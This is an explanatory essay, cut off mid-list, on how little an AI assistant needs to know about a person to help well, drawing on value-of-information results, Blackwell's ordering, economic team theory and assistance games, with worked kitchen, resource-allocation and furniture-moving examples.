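# How little an AI assistant needs to know about people to cooperate with them well

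## What does an assistant need to know about a person, and what is that knowledge worth?

An AI assistant is a computer system that acts for a person or alongside them, for example by booking a trip, writing code or handing them a tool. It has to know something about the person to be useful, but it may need to know far less than it could find out. An assistant with access to someone's messages, calendar and purchases could learn a great deal that never affects what it does.

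Several fields have studied this problem, mostly without assistants in mind. Since the 1950s, economists have studied how a group with one common interest should act when its members see different things. *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (Marschak, 1955) began that work with a particularly simple form of organisation. Philosophers and statisticians have asked why anyone should prefer to decide on more evidence rather than less. More recently, AI researchers have studied one person and one machine, where only the person knows what they want. The mathematics is much the same in all these fields, and a small kitchen example can show the basic results.

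### Goals, plans and personal facts

A person's goal is what they want, and their plan is what they will do. The formal counterpart of a plan is a policy, a rule that gives an action for everything the person might observe. Personal facts are everything else about them, such as diet, habits or health, and they matter for helping only so far as they bear on the goal or the plan. For example, if someone walks into a kitchen wanting soup, soup is the goal and "fill the kettle, unless it is already hot" is part of the plan. A personal fact might be that they gave up caffeine in March, which makes it less likely that they want tea or coffee.

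Knowing a person's goal is different from knowing their plan. Two people who both want soup may differ in whether they fill the kettle themselves, and an assistant that knows only the goal may fill it a second time. If someone fills the kettle every morning out of habit, the assistant doesn't need to do anything about hot water, whatever that person turns out to want.

An assistant sees a person's actions, but what an action reveals about the person's goal depends on the plan behind it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) treats it as a distinctive feature of the problem that the assistant's belief depends on the person's whole policy, which determines how likely the observed action was under each goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), gives an example. A person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot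 watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, and only the person knows θ.

Suppose θ is 0.52. Someone who works as if alone makes two paperclips, since these are worth slightly more. A robot that takes this as a preference for paperclips then makes 90 of them, worth 46.8, when 50 of each item would have been worth 50. A person who plans to teach can instead make one of each, at a loss of 0.04 on their own two items, and a robot that knows of this plan then makes 50 of each. The robot should therefore draw different conclusions about θ from the same two paperclips, depending on who made them and why. It also doesn't need the exact value of θ, because its best choice depends only on whether θ is below 4/9, above 5/9 or in between.

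### Teams, policies and the value of information

Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, describes a team as a number of decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and act on possibly different information. In symbols, let x be the state of the world, which includes whatever the person wants. Member i observes $y_i$ and acts by a policy $\gamma_i$, so the action is $\gamma_i(y_i)$. The information structure μ specifies which member knows what when acting; Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams*, write it as the joint probability distribution of the state and everyone's observations. The team's expected payoff is then

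$$J(\mu,\gamma)=\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[r(x,\gamma_1(y_1),\dots,\gamma_n(y_n))\big]$$

with a single payoff r for everybody. Write V(μ) for the highest J that any combination of policies reaches. Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, suggest a picture for this: a systems engineer programs a set of computers, joined by channels of limited capacity, to get the most out of the whole system.

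A best response is a policy that does at least as well as any other, given the partner's policy. For an assistant A and a person H, it is any $\gamma_A$ that maximises $J(\mu,\gamma_H,\gamma_A)$ with $\gamma_H$ held fixed. Two policies can be best responses to each other and still make a poor pair, because neither partner gains by being the only one to abandon a bad convention. V(μ) is the value that the best pair achieves.

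In an assistance game, a person and an assistant share a payoff, but at the start only the person knows what it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the payoff as $r(s,a_H,a_A;\theta)$, where $s$ is the situation, $a_H$ and $a_A$ are the person's and the assistant's actions, and $\theta$ stands for what the person wants. Both know how probable each $\theta$ is, but only the person knows which one is true. Researchers still use much the same framework. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated version in which the assistant sees only the person's actions.

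Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the original game has an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current situation, the person's knowledge of θ, and the robot's belief about θ. That belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning a summary that allows decisions as good as the full information would. The assistant can therefore discard the record of what the person did once it has updated its belief. The proof assumes that both the person and the robot see the situation in full, and that only θ is hidden from the robot.

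Two measures of information remain. Entropy, $H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$, measures in bits how uncertain one is: four equally likely goals make two bits, or two well-chosen yes-or-no questions. The value of information is the expected gain from choosing after learning something (y) instead of before:

$$\mathbb{E}_y\big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[r\mid a,y]\big]-\max_a \mathbb{E}[r\mid a]$$

Entropy ignores what the assistant can do with an answer. The value of information depends on nothing else.

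### The kettle example

A person wants tea, coffee, soup or salad, each with probability 1/4. The assistant only has time to either boil the kettle, which helps with the first three, or wash lettuce, which helps with salad. Useful help is worth 1 and useless help is worth 0. An assistant that knows nothing about the person's goal should boil the kettle, which gets it 0.75 on average.

| What the assistant learns first | Bits | Expected payoff | Value of the information |
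|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Tea or not | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0 |
| A drink or food | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Salad or not | 0.81 | 1 | 0.25 |
| The exact goal | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |

Knowing whether the goal is salad is as useful to the assistant as knowing the exact goal, because it does the same thing for tea, coffee and soup. The exact goal carries 2 bits of information, but only $-\tfrac14\log_2\tfrac14-\tfrac34\log_2\tfrac34$, or about 0.81 bits, affect what the assistant does. The other 1.19 bits distinguish between tea, coffee and soup.

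The middle rows show that the number of bits an assistant has about someone is a poor guide to how well it can help them. "Tea or not" has exactly as many bits as "salad or not" but is worth nothing, because the kettle is still the better choice after either answer. "A drink or food" has more bits and is also worth nothing. If the answer is "food", soup and salad are equally likely, so the assistant can do no better than before.

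Whether information about a person is useful depends on the assistant's options and on the odds. If the assistant has a third option, setting out a teabag, the answer to "tea or not" may become useful. If the probability that the person wants salad is p, the answer to "salad or not" is worth the smaller of p and 1 − p, so it is worth 0.02 for someone who wants salad one day in fifty. Plans can be grouped in a similar way, with partner policies that call for the same best replies forming a strategic equivalence class.

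### Why free information cannot hurt a team

The classic result is that a single decision-maker who gives up nothing by learning has no reason to prefer ignorance. The statistician Leonard Savage explained why: "the person is free to ignore the observation" (quoted in Wheeler, *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*). I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts that Frank Ramsey had already written one in an unpublished note and that Hosiasson had printed a related argument in 1931.

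Good's proof compares the expected payoffs of deciding before and after an observation. Let f(a, k) be the payoff from act a when the observation is k, multiplied by the probability of k. Someone who decides before looking must pick one act for all outcomes, so their best expected payoff is $\max_a\sum_k f(a,k)$. Someone who looks first can pick the best act for each outcome, which gives $\sum_k\max_a f(a,k)$. This is never smaller, because they can still pick the same act every time. In the kettle example, boiling contributes 0.75 under "not salad" and 0 under "salad", while washing contributes 0 and 0.25, so looking first raises the expected payoff from 0.75 to 1. The two payoffs are equal only when some act is best whatever the observation, as with "tea or not".

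The guarantee applies to the average outcome, calculated before the observation arrives. Suppose the assistant gets a hint about "salad or not" that is right 90% of the time. Following it yields 0.9 on average, a gain of 0.15. But in 7.5% of cases the hint leads the assistant to wash lettuce for somebody who wanted a hot drink or soup, and it would have done better without the hint. If the hint is right 75% of the time or less, the kettle is at least as good a choice whichever answer the hint gives, so the hint is worth nothing.

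The extension to teams takes a few lines. Let $\gamma^*$ be policies that reach V(μ). Let μ′ be an information structure that gives some members an extra signal on top of what they observe under μ. Under μ′ every member can still play $\gamma_i^*(y_i)$ and disregard the extra signal, and the team then gets exactly V(μ). The best combination of policies under μ′ does at least that well, so

$$V(\mu')\ge V(\mu).$$

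The argument works for a signal about anything, such as a goal, a habit or a medical condition. If the assistant is unsure of the person's plan, x includes the plan too. The argument assumes that the team finds its best policies. But when the person's policy stays the same, the assistant faces a single-person decision problem, and Good's proof applies directly.

The question is harder when team members can influence what the others see. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, describe a person who asks for a list of available versions of CUDA, a software package for graphics processors. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with the rest of the system, but it can communicate this only by removing entries from the list. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible ones. A person who knows this policy learns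 more from the short list than from the full one, because every entry left on it works. Emmons and colleagues prove that, when information is judged by the assistant's whole policy in this way, every such game has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant withholds nothing.

### Blackwell's ordering of information

Adding a signal is one way of having more information. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell found a test that covers any two sources. Source B is a garbling of source A if someone who sees only A's signal could manufacture B's signal from it, with dice if necessary, without any further look at the true state:

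$$Q_B(y'\mid x)=\sum_y K(y'\mid y)\,Q_A(y\mid x)$$

Each Q gives the probability of a signal in a given state, and K describes how to produce one signal from the other. The 90% hint is a garbling of the true answer to "salad or not" because it can be produced by flipping that answer one time in ten.

Blackwell's theorem, in its original finite setting, is that A serves at least as well as B in every decision problem exactly when B is a garbling of A. One direction is Savage's remark again, since whoever has A can simulate B and act on the result. The harder direction is to show that whenever B is not a garbling of A, B does better in some decision problem.

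Blackwell's order ranks one answer above another only if it is at least as useful in every decision problem. "The exact goal" ranks above every other row of the table because each of the other answers follows from it. "Tea or not" and "salad or not" can't be ranked against each other, because neither follows from the other and which is more useful depends on whether the assistant handles teabags or lettuce. Blackwell's order therefore suits an assistant whose future tasks nobody can foresee, but it is too strict for one with a known, narrow job. In the kettle example, knowing the exact goal is worth exactly as much as knowing "salad or not", even though it ranks higher.

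Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya (2010), in *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests*, extended the comparison to players with a common interest. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel extended it to teams of any finite size and to continuous observations, under a technical condition on how the observations depend on one another. Each member must be able to produce their own poorer signal from their own richer one, using shared randomness if needed but without seeing a colleague's signal. This restriction matters for assistants because team members don't automatically have each other's information. In the kettle example, the person knows the goal perfectly from the start, but the assistant still gets only 0.75.

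Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel also extend to teams a graded version that Lucien Le Cam devised for single decision-makers. If one information structure can imitate another to within ε, and payoffs are no larger than 1 in size, then a team using the first can get within ε of any result it could get using the second. Small shortfalls in what an assistant knows therefore lower the team's payoff only slightly, provided the stakes are bounded.

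### What a case for knowing less can rest on

Free information cannot lower the best payoff a team can reach, so anyone arguing for an assistant that knows less has to reject one of the conditions behind that result. The most obvious condition is that the information is free. Good specified that the cost of collecting and using the evidence must be negligible, and Groves and Radner thought that in any complex system where observation, communication and computation are costly, a complete exchange of information will probably not be worthwhile. In the kitchen example, asking "salad or not?" is no longer worthwhile once the interruption lowers the payoff by more than 0.25.

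Limited reasoning is another. The best pair of policies may exist but be too hard to compute. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient learning methods for their repeated game that approach a fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best payoff in hindsight, and prove that guaranteeing a better fraction is computationally intractable. Good's proof also assumes that the decision-maker has one definite probability for everything. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that, under the plausible existing decision theories, the theorem does not generalise to agents whose beliefs are ranges of probabilities, and Wheeler reaches a similar conclusion.

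Errors do more direct damage, because a member who makes mistakes may be unable to ignore the extra information. Emmons and colleagues imagine a person choosing between two settings of a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal chances. A short summary states which is better, and the full manual also states by how much. The person picks each setting with a probability proportional to the exponential of its expected value, so they make more mistakes when the values are close. With the summary, they always choose between expected values of 4 and 0, and get about 3.93 on average. With the manual, they choose between 1 and 0 half the time, often pick the worse setting in those cases, and average about 3.86 overall. An assistant with the same pattern of error would also do worse with the manual than with the summary.

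Misplaced trust can do far more harm than that. Good's theorem measures the gain by the decision-maker's own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose the kitchen assistant believes its hint about salad is right 90% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. If it follows the hint, it expects 0.9 but gets 0.6 on average, which is worse than the 0.75 it got without the hint. This seems the most worrying of the exceptions for assistants that guess people's wishes from little data, because the bad hint looks to them like an improvement.

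The proof also requires a shared payoff, so it fails when the parties' aims differ. The payoff r in the kettle example counts the help but not any dislike the person has of disclosing what they want. If the person dislikes telling the assistant the exact goal even slightly more than telling it "salad or not", the two questions are no longer equally good, and the coarser one is better.

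## How little must the members of a team tell one another?

The economic theory of teams began with the cost of information. *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation* (Arrow, 1982) describes an inconsistency in earlier work on economic planning. Economists justified decentralised decisions by the cost of sending all information to one place, yet they looked for procedures that would reach the allocation that complete information would produce. That goal makes sense only if information costs almost nothing. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, who set out their theory in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), instead took a limited amount of communication as given and looked for the best rules that team members could follow within that limit. The members still know different things when they act, so it matters who makes each decision.

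Sometimes team members don't have to tell one another anything. In *Team Decision Theory*, Mahajan and Yüksel give an example with three possible states of the world, A, B and C. Member 1 can tell only whether the state is A, and member 2 can tell only whether it is C. Member 1 chooses up or down, member 2 chooses left or right, and both want the smallest loss.

| State | Probability | Best pair of actions | Loss |
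|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | Up, right | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | Down, right | 1 |
| C | 0.4 | Down, left | 0 |

In state B, neither member knows the state. They could work it out together, but they don't need to. Member 1 should go up in A and down otherwise, and member 2 should go left in C and right otherwise. Each can do this using only what they see, so no conversation could lower their expected loss of 0.3.

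A team usually does worse when its members don't communicate, but knowing the probabilities of one another's circumstances makes up for part of the loss. Arrow describes managers who each hold a stock of a different resource. A unit of their joint product takes one unit of every resource, so anything a manager contributes beyond the smallest contribution is wasted. Each resource also has another, less valuable use, and no manager knows the others' stocks. Arrow proves that the best rule is for each manager to contribute their whole stock up to a common ceiling, worked out in advance, and put the rest to its other use.

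For example, suppose two resources have independent stocks, each equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A unit of the joint product is worth 1, and a unit of either resource is worth 0.25 in its other use. Arrow's formula gives a ceiling of 0.5. The expected total value is 0.25 with no joint production, about 0.354 with the ceiling, and about 0.417 if both managers know both stocks. The ceiling therefore achieves five-eighths of the possible gain without any messages between the managers.

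### Radner's theorem

Each member's best rule generally depends on everyone else's rule, which makes the best combination hard to find. Radner solved one broad case in *Team Decision Problems* (Radner and Marschak, 1955), which he published in a journal in 1962. In this case, the loss is quadratic in the members' actions, the uncertain quantities jointly follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and no member's action affects what another member sees. Every member's best rule is then linear, meaning that the action is a fixed weighted sum of what the member observes, plus a constant.

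Ho and Chu (1972), in *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems*, give a compact derivation. Let u collect the members' actions and x the uncertain quantities, and let the team minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac12u^\top Qu+u^\top Sx+u^\top c\big],$$

where Q is positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Member i, who sees $y_i$, has a best response to the others' rules when

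$$Q_{ii}\gamma_i(y_i)+\sum_{j\neq i}Q_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}[\gamma_j(y_j)\mid y_i]+S_i\,\mathbb{E}[x\mid y_i]+c_i=0.$$

So each member must estimate both the state of the world and what the others will do. When the quantities are Gaussian, the best estimate of one from another is linear. If the others follow linear rules, member i's best response is therefore also linear, and its weights come from solving linear equations. Because the loss is strictly convex, these conditions have only one solution, the optimum.

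Two policies that are best responses to each other cannot make a poor pair here, as they could in the previous section. Mahajan and Yüksel state the general result that rules that are best responses to each other are the best possible if no member affects what another sees and the loss is convex and continuously differentiable in the actions. The result doesn't cover a choice between boiling a kettle and washing lettuce, because there is nothing halfway between them.

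A person and an assistant who share some work can show what the theorem means in practice. Let x be the amount by which today's work exceeds the usual amount, with mean 0 and variance 1. The person does h more than usual and the assistant does a more than usual. The loss is $(x-h-a)^2+h^2+a^2$, so unfinished work and departures from routine both cost something. The person sees x. The assistant sees only y = x + w, where the noise w is independent and also has variance 1, so its best estimate of x is y/2. The two conditions become

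$$2h+\mathbb{E}[a\mid x]=x,\qquad 2a+\mathbb{E}[h\mid y]=\tfrac{y}{2}.$$

The solution is h = 3x/7 and a = y/7, with an expected loss of 3/7, or about 0.43.

If the person and the assistant both saw x, each would do x/3, and the expected loss would be about 0.33. When the assistant sees only y, the person should do more than x/3, because the assistant responds only weakly to x, and the assistant should therefore do less than y/6, which is a third of its estimate of x. If they do exactly x/3 and y/6 instead, the expected loss is 4/9, or about 0.44, compared with 0.5 if the assistant saw nothing. The error is small in this example, but it shows that the assistant's best action depends on how the person allows for the assistant's ignorance. Gattami's *Deterministic Team Problems with Signaling* recalls that researchers believed for a while that using an estimate in place of the unknown value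 in this way was optimal for teams.

### One number per enterprise

Groves and Radner used Radner's theorem to calculate what different messages are worth in an organisation that shares out a scarce resource. It has n enterprises, each with a manager who observes two numbers about their own production conditions, α and β. That manager also makes a local decision L, such as which technique to use. A separate resource manager observes the total supply of the resource and divides it among the enterprises. An enterprise that receives K units produces

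$$2\alpha K+2\beta L-K^2-2qKL-L^2.$$

A larger α makes the resource more productive in that enterprise, and a larger β does the same for the local decision. The number q is the same for every enterprise and lies between −1 and 1. When q is positive, the resource and the local decision partly replace each other. The team wants the highest expected total output. In the simplest version, the enterprises' conditions all follow the same distribution and are independent of each other and of the supply.

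Groves and Radner compare four information structures:

| Information structure | What an enterprise manager knows | What the resource manager knows |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | Own α and β | Supply |
| One price and one demand each | Own α and β, supply | Supply, one number from each enterprise |
| Complete exchange with the center | Own α and β, supply | Supply, every α and β |
| Complete communication | Everything | Everything |

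The second structure imitates a market. The resource manager announces a price, which reveals the supply, and each enterprise replies with the amount it would buy at that price. Everyone then acts without a second round of messages. Groves and Radner name it after Lange and Lerner, two economists who described how planners could use prices.

Their first result is that one demand per enterprise gives exactly the same expected output as a full report of α and β. The reason is easiest to see in a simplified case where the enterprise sees its allocation K before choosing L. Its best local decision is then L = β − qK. Substituting this into the output gives

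$$\beta^2+2vK-(1-q^2)K^2,\qquad v=\alpha-q\beta.$$

The term β² doesn't depend on the allocation, so the resource manager can ignore it. Everything else about the enterprise enters through v.

If q = 0.5, an enterprise with α = 3 and β = 2 has the same v as one with α = 2.5 and β = 1, namely v = 2. Their outputs from K units of the resource are 4 + 4K − 0.75K² and 1 + 4K − 0.75K², so the first always produces 3 more than the second when both receive the same amount. If a unit of the resource costs 1 and a unit of output is worth 1, both ask for 2 units of the resource, although the first then chooses L = 1 and the second L = 0. The resource manager cannot tell them apart by their demands, and doesn't need to, because an extra unit of the resource adds the same output in both.

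In the original model, the enterprise must choose L without seeing its allocation, and v is still enough. The enterprise sets L to β minus q times the allocation it expects. An extra unit of the resource is then worth 2v − 2K, plus 2q² times the expected allocation. The expected allocation depends only on v and the supply, so α and β again matter only through v.

A single number could carry a full report if someone interleaved the digits of α and β. Groves and Radner acknowledge that such a message conveys more than the demand does, but they prove that the extra information is worth nothing to the team, because the best allocation rule with full reports uses only v.

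Their second result compares the demand scheme with complete communication. Under the demand scheme, an enterprise doesn't know the other enterprises' demands, so it has to guess how much it will receive. When there are many independent enterprises, the average demand is easy to predict, so the guess is good. Groves and Radner show that the total loss stays below a constant however many enterprises there are, while the gain from exchanging prices and demands grows at least in proportion to the number of enterprises. The percentage loss therefore goes to zero as that number grows.

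The loss is already small for moderate numbers. With a known supply, their formulas make the gain over no communication equal to

$$\frac{(n-1)\,\mathrm{Var}(v)}{1-q^2(n-1)/n}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{(n-1)\,\mathrm{Var}(v)}{1-q^2}$$

for the demand scheme and complete communication respectively. At q = 0.5, complete communication would add 1/(3n) to the gain from the demand scheme. That is about 17% with two enterprises, 3.3% with ten and 0.3% with a hundred.

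### Large teams

The result for large teams doesn't depend on the convenient assumption of quadratic payoffs. In *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams*, Arrow and Radner (1979) compare an arrangement in which everyone has full information with one in which the resource manager has full information but each process manager knows only about their own process. When the team is large, the extra communication in the first arrangement adds almost nothing to expected average output, provided that the processes' parameters are independent and follow the same distribution, and that certain regularity conditions hold.

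Members of a large team can tell one another even less. In *Efficiency of Resource Allocation by Uninformed Demand*, Groves and Hart study firms that each send one demand, based only on local information, without first being told a price. Each firm receives exactly what it asks for until the resource runs out, and later firms get nothing. If the demands are suitably calculated, then as the number of firms grows, output per firm approaches the best that complete information would allow.

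This result relies mostly on knowledge of the population, so one unusual member can spoil it. *Decentralized Allocation of Resources Among Many Producers* (Artstein and Wets, 1989) gives an example with n producers and n units of a resource. All but one of the producers turn a unit of the resource into 2 units of output, and the exception turns it into 3. As n grows, the exception's share of the population approaches zero, and a plan based on population statistics yields an average output of 2. Giving the whole resource to the exception would yield an average of 3, so a team of any size loses a third of its possible output unless someone reports who the exception is. The paper also proves that the population-based plan works if, at the prices it implies, no small group of producers can account for a large share of the profits.

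### Summaries that work for any task

The number v works because of the particular payoff. Lemon and Lall's *Approximate Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* describes a test of whether a team's summaries are as good as the full measurements for every payoff. Each member j makes a measurement $y_j$ but keeps only a summary $s_j$ of it. In the test, which is the team version of the garbling test in the previous section, each member makes up a measurement using their own summary and random numbers that all the members share. The summaries pass if the made-up measurements have the same joint distribution with the state x as the real ones.

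In symbols, there must be probabilities θ(g) such that

$$p(x,y)=\sum_g\theta(g)\,p(x,g(s)),$$

where each g gives every member j a separate rule $g_j(s_j)$. Lemon and Lall call summaries that pass this test weak team sufficient statistics. They had already proved that passing is necessary and sufficient for the summaries to be as good as the measurements in every task.

Jeffrey Wu and Sanjay Lall had earlier proposed a stricter test, in which the made-up measurements must also have the right joint distribution with the summaries. In an example that separates the two tests, two members both see two fair coins, but only the first matters for the task. Member 1 remembers both coins, and member 2 remembers only the first. To simulate what they saw, they can toss a shared coin and both pretend it was the second one. The made-up pair of coins has the right relation to the first coin, so the summaries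 pass the weaker test. They fail the stricter test because member 1 remembers how the second coin really fell, and member 2 cannot reproduce that result.

The second coin is irrelevant to the task, but because both members saw it, they could use it to coordinate. They might both go left after heads and right after tails. If member 2 forgets the coin, they can no longer coordinate this way unless they have another source of shared randomness. Yet the summaries would pass both tests if member 1 forgot the coin too.

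Such coordination cannot raise the best expected result for a fixed team payoff, since tossing a coin between two joint plans does no better on average than the better of the two. If both members just need to go the same way, for example, they can agree always to go left. The coin becomes useful if they must also keep an opponent guessing. Another advantage of the stricter test, reported by Lemon (2017) in *Sufficient and approximately sufficient statistics for team decision problems*, is that members can efficiently update Wu and Lall's summaries even when their own actions change the world, whereas they can update summaries under the weaker definition only when their actions don't.

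Like Blackwell's order, both tests are too strict when the task is known and narrow. The number v would fail them because nobody can simulate α and β from v alone, but v is enough to divide the resource.

Lemon and Lall also bound the loss when a summary is only approximately sufficient. Let d be the total-variation distance between the true joint distribution of state and measurements and the closest one that the members can simulate. Total-variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If C* is the lowest expected cost that the team can reach, then

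$$C^*(s)\le C^*(y)+2d\,\lVert C\rVert_\infty,$$

where the last factor is the largest size that the cost can have. If no cost is larger than 1 in size and d is 0.05, the summaries cost the team at most 0.1.

The true loss can be much smaller than the bound. In one of Lemon and Lall's examples, x is equally likely to be 1 or 2. Three clues all show 1 if x is 1. If x is 2, each clue is equally likely to show 1 or 2, independently of the others. Two members each see a private clue and a common one, but each can keep only one of the two. Whichever clues they keep, the bound on the loss is 0.375 times the largest penalty. Suppose member 1 must guess x, and the penalty for a wrong guess is 1. Dropping a clue then raises the expected penalty from 0.125 to 0.25, and this increase of 0.125 is a third of the bound.

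Lemon and Lall also tried three other measures of distance in this example, and by all three the worst choice was for both members to keep the common clue. Shared random numbers already let the members coordinate without it, so they do better to preserve more separate clues about x.

### What the small messages depend on

The members in these models need few messages partly because they know a lot beforehand. They know the probability of every supply and production condition, and the resource manager also knows q. If q varied between enterprises and the resource manager didn't know it, v would no longer be enough. The quadratic payoff is another reason they need few messages, although Groves and Radner mention that each of their results has an approximate counterpart for other payoffs.

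Everyone must also want the same thing. *Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) points out that a manager who cares about their own unit may gain by sending false information to the head of the organisation. In the allocation model, for instance, an enterprise that wants a larger share can overstate its demand. Paying every manager a fixed share of the organisation's total payoff removes this conflict, but then one manager's mistakes reduce everyone's pay. For organisations whose units interact only through the head, Groves derives other pay rules that lead managers to report truthfully without the head needing to know anything more.

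The theory becomes much harder when one member's action affects what another sees. Ho and Chu show that linear rules remain optimal if a member always knows everything known to those whose actions affect what that member sees. Without this condition they can fail, as Hans Witsenhausen showed in 1968 with an example that has only two members. The first sees x and adds an adjustment $u_0$. The second sees x + $u_0$ plus noise and chooses $u_1$. They want to minimise the expected value of

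$$k\,u_0^2+(x+u_0-u_1)^2.$$

All the uncertain quantities are Gaussian and the cost is quadratic, but the best rules are not linear. The first member can use the adjustment to send a message about x, for instance by moving x towards one of a few values that the second member can recognise despite the noise. Gattami reported in 2011 that the optimal solution was still unknown.

Even without such signals, finding the best rules can take too long. Tsitsiklis and Athans proved in 1985 that the general team problem is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. The difficulty comes from the number of possible policies. A member with 30 possible observations and two actions has about a billion policies, so a pair of such members has about 10¹⁸ combinations. If each member instead acts on a summary with only three possible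 values, the pair has 64. Lemon and Lall therefore argue that it may help to discard even some useful information if doing so gives the team a problem it can solve.

### One person and one assistant

The idea behind the single number v also applies directly to an assistant dividing limited time among a person's tasks. Let K be the assistant's time on a task and L the person's effort, and suppose the person can see how much help each task gets before deciding how hard to work on it. By the output formula, the first bit of help on a task is worth 2v per unit of time, once the person has adjusted their effort. The person can report that value without explaining how they work or why the task is difficult, so those details stay private.

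For example, suppose q is 0.5 and an assistant has 6 hours for three tasks with v equal to 2, 2 and 0.5. Its best allocation gives each task an equal share plus an adjustment for how far its v lies from the average:

$$K_i=\frac{6}{3}+\frac{v_i-1.5}{0.75}.$$

This comes to about 2.7 hours each for the first two tasks and 0.7 for the third. Because the person sees the allocation before acting, three numbers are enough to produce the same output as complete communication. The assistant still needs to know q, which describes how much its help replaces the person's own effort.

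The results for large teams are less helpful here because they assume that a team has many independent members, whose differences average out, and that it is judged by its average output. One person's tasks tend to vary together, for instance when an illness makes all of them harder. An assistant that serves a million people could use population statistics to plan well on average and still serve someone with unusual needs badly. As with the exceptional producer, the assistant has to find out that this person is different.

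What the person reports also matters more than how much they report. *TeamGym* (2026), which studies AI agents that hold different pieces of information, notes that the share of members who send a message cannot by itself explain success. Success depends on whether the messages bring out and preserve the pieces needed for the decision. Exchanging opinions may not do this. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) discusses procedures in which two agents repeatedly report their current beliefs or best responses, and observes that guaranteeing good decisions has required extra assumptions about the probabilities or the decision.

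Suppose a person and an assistant each see the result of a different fair coin toss, and the assistant has to say whether the two coins match. Both think the chance of a match is 50%. If they tell each other only this probability, they agree immediately, but the assistant still has to guess. If the person instead tells the assistant "heads" or "tails", which takes one bit, the assistant can answer correctly every time.

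## Which facts about a partner's plan change the best reply?

Drivers need to know which side of the road other people drive on, but not where those people are going or whether their cars have manual gearboxes. *Who Needs to Know?* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce a method for finding the facts about a partner's plan that matter, which it defines as those that change which of an agent's own policies are best. The method summarises what a partner is going to do, whereas the summaries in the previous section covered what team members have seen.

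### Grouping plans by their best responses

An assistant may have several best responses to a single policy of the person's, and the method compares whole sets of best responses. Suppose the assistant has narrowed the person's policy down to a set S. Lauffer and colleagues call S strategically unambiguous if every policy in it has the same set of best responses. The assistant then knows which of its own policies are best, even if it can't tell which policy in S the person follows. A set with a single policy is always unambiguous, but it may be far more specific than the assistant needs. An unambiguous set contains no irrelevant information if adding any other policy would make it ambiguous.

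A strategic equivalence class is a set of all partner policies that have the same best responses. Lauffer and colleagues prove in their first theorem that these classes are exactly the unambiguous sets that contain no irrelevant information.

All policies in a class have the same best responses, so the class is unambiguous. Every policy outside it has different best responses, so adding one would make the class ambiguous. The class therefore contains no irrelevant information. Conversely, let S be an unambiguous set that contains no irrelevant information, and let B be the set of best responses that its policies share. If a policy outside S also had B as its set of best responses, adding it would leave S unambiguous, which contradicts the assumption. So S contains every policy with best responses B, and is therefore a class.

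Every policy belongs to exactly one class. An assistant that wants to know all its best responses therefore needs to know the person's class, and nothing more. Lauffer and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which X has two actions, Y has three, and both receive the same payoff:

| | Y plays C | Y plays D | Y plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| X plays A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X plays B | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Let d be the probability that Y plays D. Then A earns 1 − d on average and B earns d. X should play A if d is below 1/2 and B if d is above 1/2, and can play either if d is 1/2. Y can mix the three actions in infinitely many ways, but these fall into only three classes. Someone who plays C 60% of the time, D 30% and E 10% is in the same class as someone who always plays E.

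Policies in the same class can still lead to different payoffs. If d is 0.1, A earns 0.9, and if d is 0.4, it earns 0.6. Lauffer and colleagues therefore also define valued classes, which group two policies together only if they have the same best responses and those responses earn the same amount. In this game, every value of d has its own valued class. X doesn't need that much detail to choose between A and B, but would need it to decide whether to play this game or do something else.

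### Plans with several steps

An assistant often faces that kind of decision when a task has several steps, because its first action determines which situation it will be in later. Suppose an assistant can help a person move either a sofa or a table. After the assistant chooses, it and the person each go to the front or back door without seeing which door the other picked. If they pick different doors, nothing gets moved and the payoff is 0. Moving the sofa is worth 3 through the front door and 1 through the back. Moving the table is worth 2 through either door. The person's plan specifies a door for each item, so there are four possible plans.

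| Person's door for the sofa | Person's door for the table | Assistant's best response | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front | Front | Sofa, front door | 3 |
| Front | Back | Sofa, front door | 3 |
| Back | Front | Table, front door | 2 |
| Back | Back | Table, back door | 2 |

The classes are easiest to find by working backwards. At the last step, the assistant should match the person's door, and each match has a known value. One step earlier, the assistant compares these values to choose between the sofa and the table. If the person would take the sofa through the front door, the sofa is worth 3 and the table 2, so the assistant chooses the sofa. The person's door for the table then makes no difference, so the first two plans belong to one class. If the person would take the sofa through the back door, the assistant chooses the table and needs to know which door the person would use for it.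 The four plans therefore form three classes.

Lauffer and colleagues prove that this works in general. Call what the assistant has seen and done so far its history, h. Two partner policies are in the same valued class at h exactly when two conditions hold:

1. They make the same current actions best for the assistant, and those actions have the same value.
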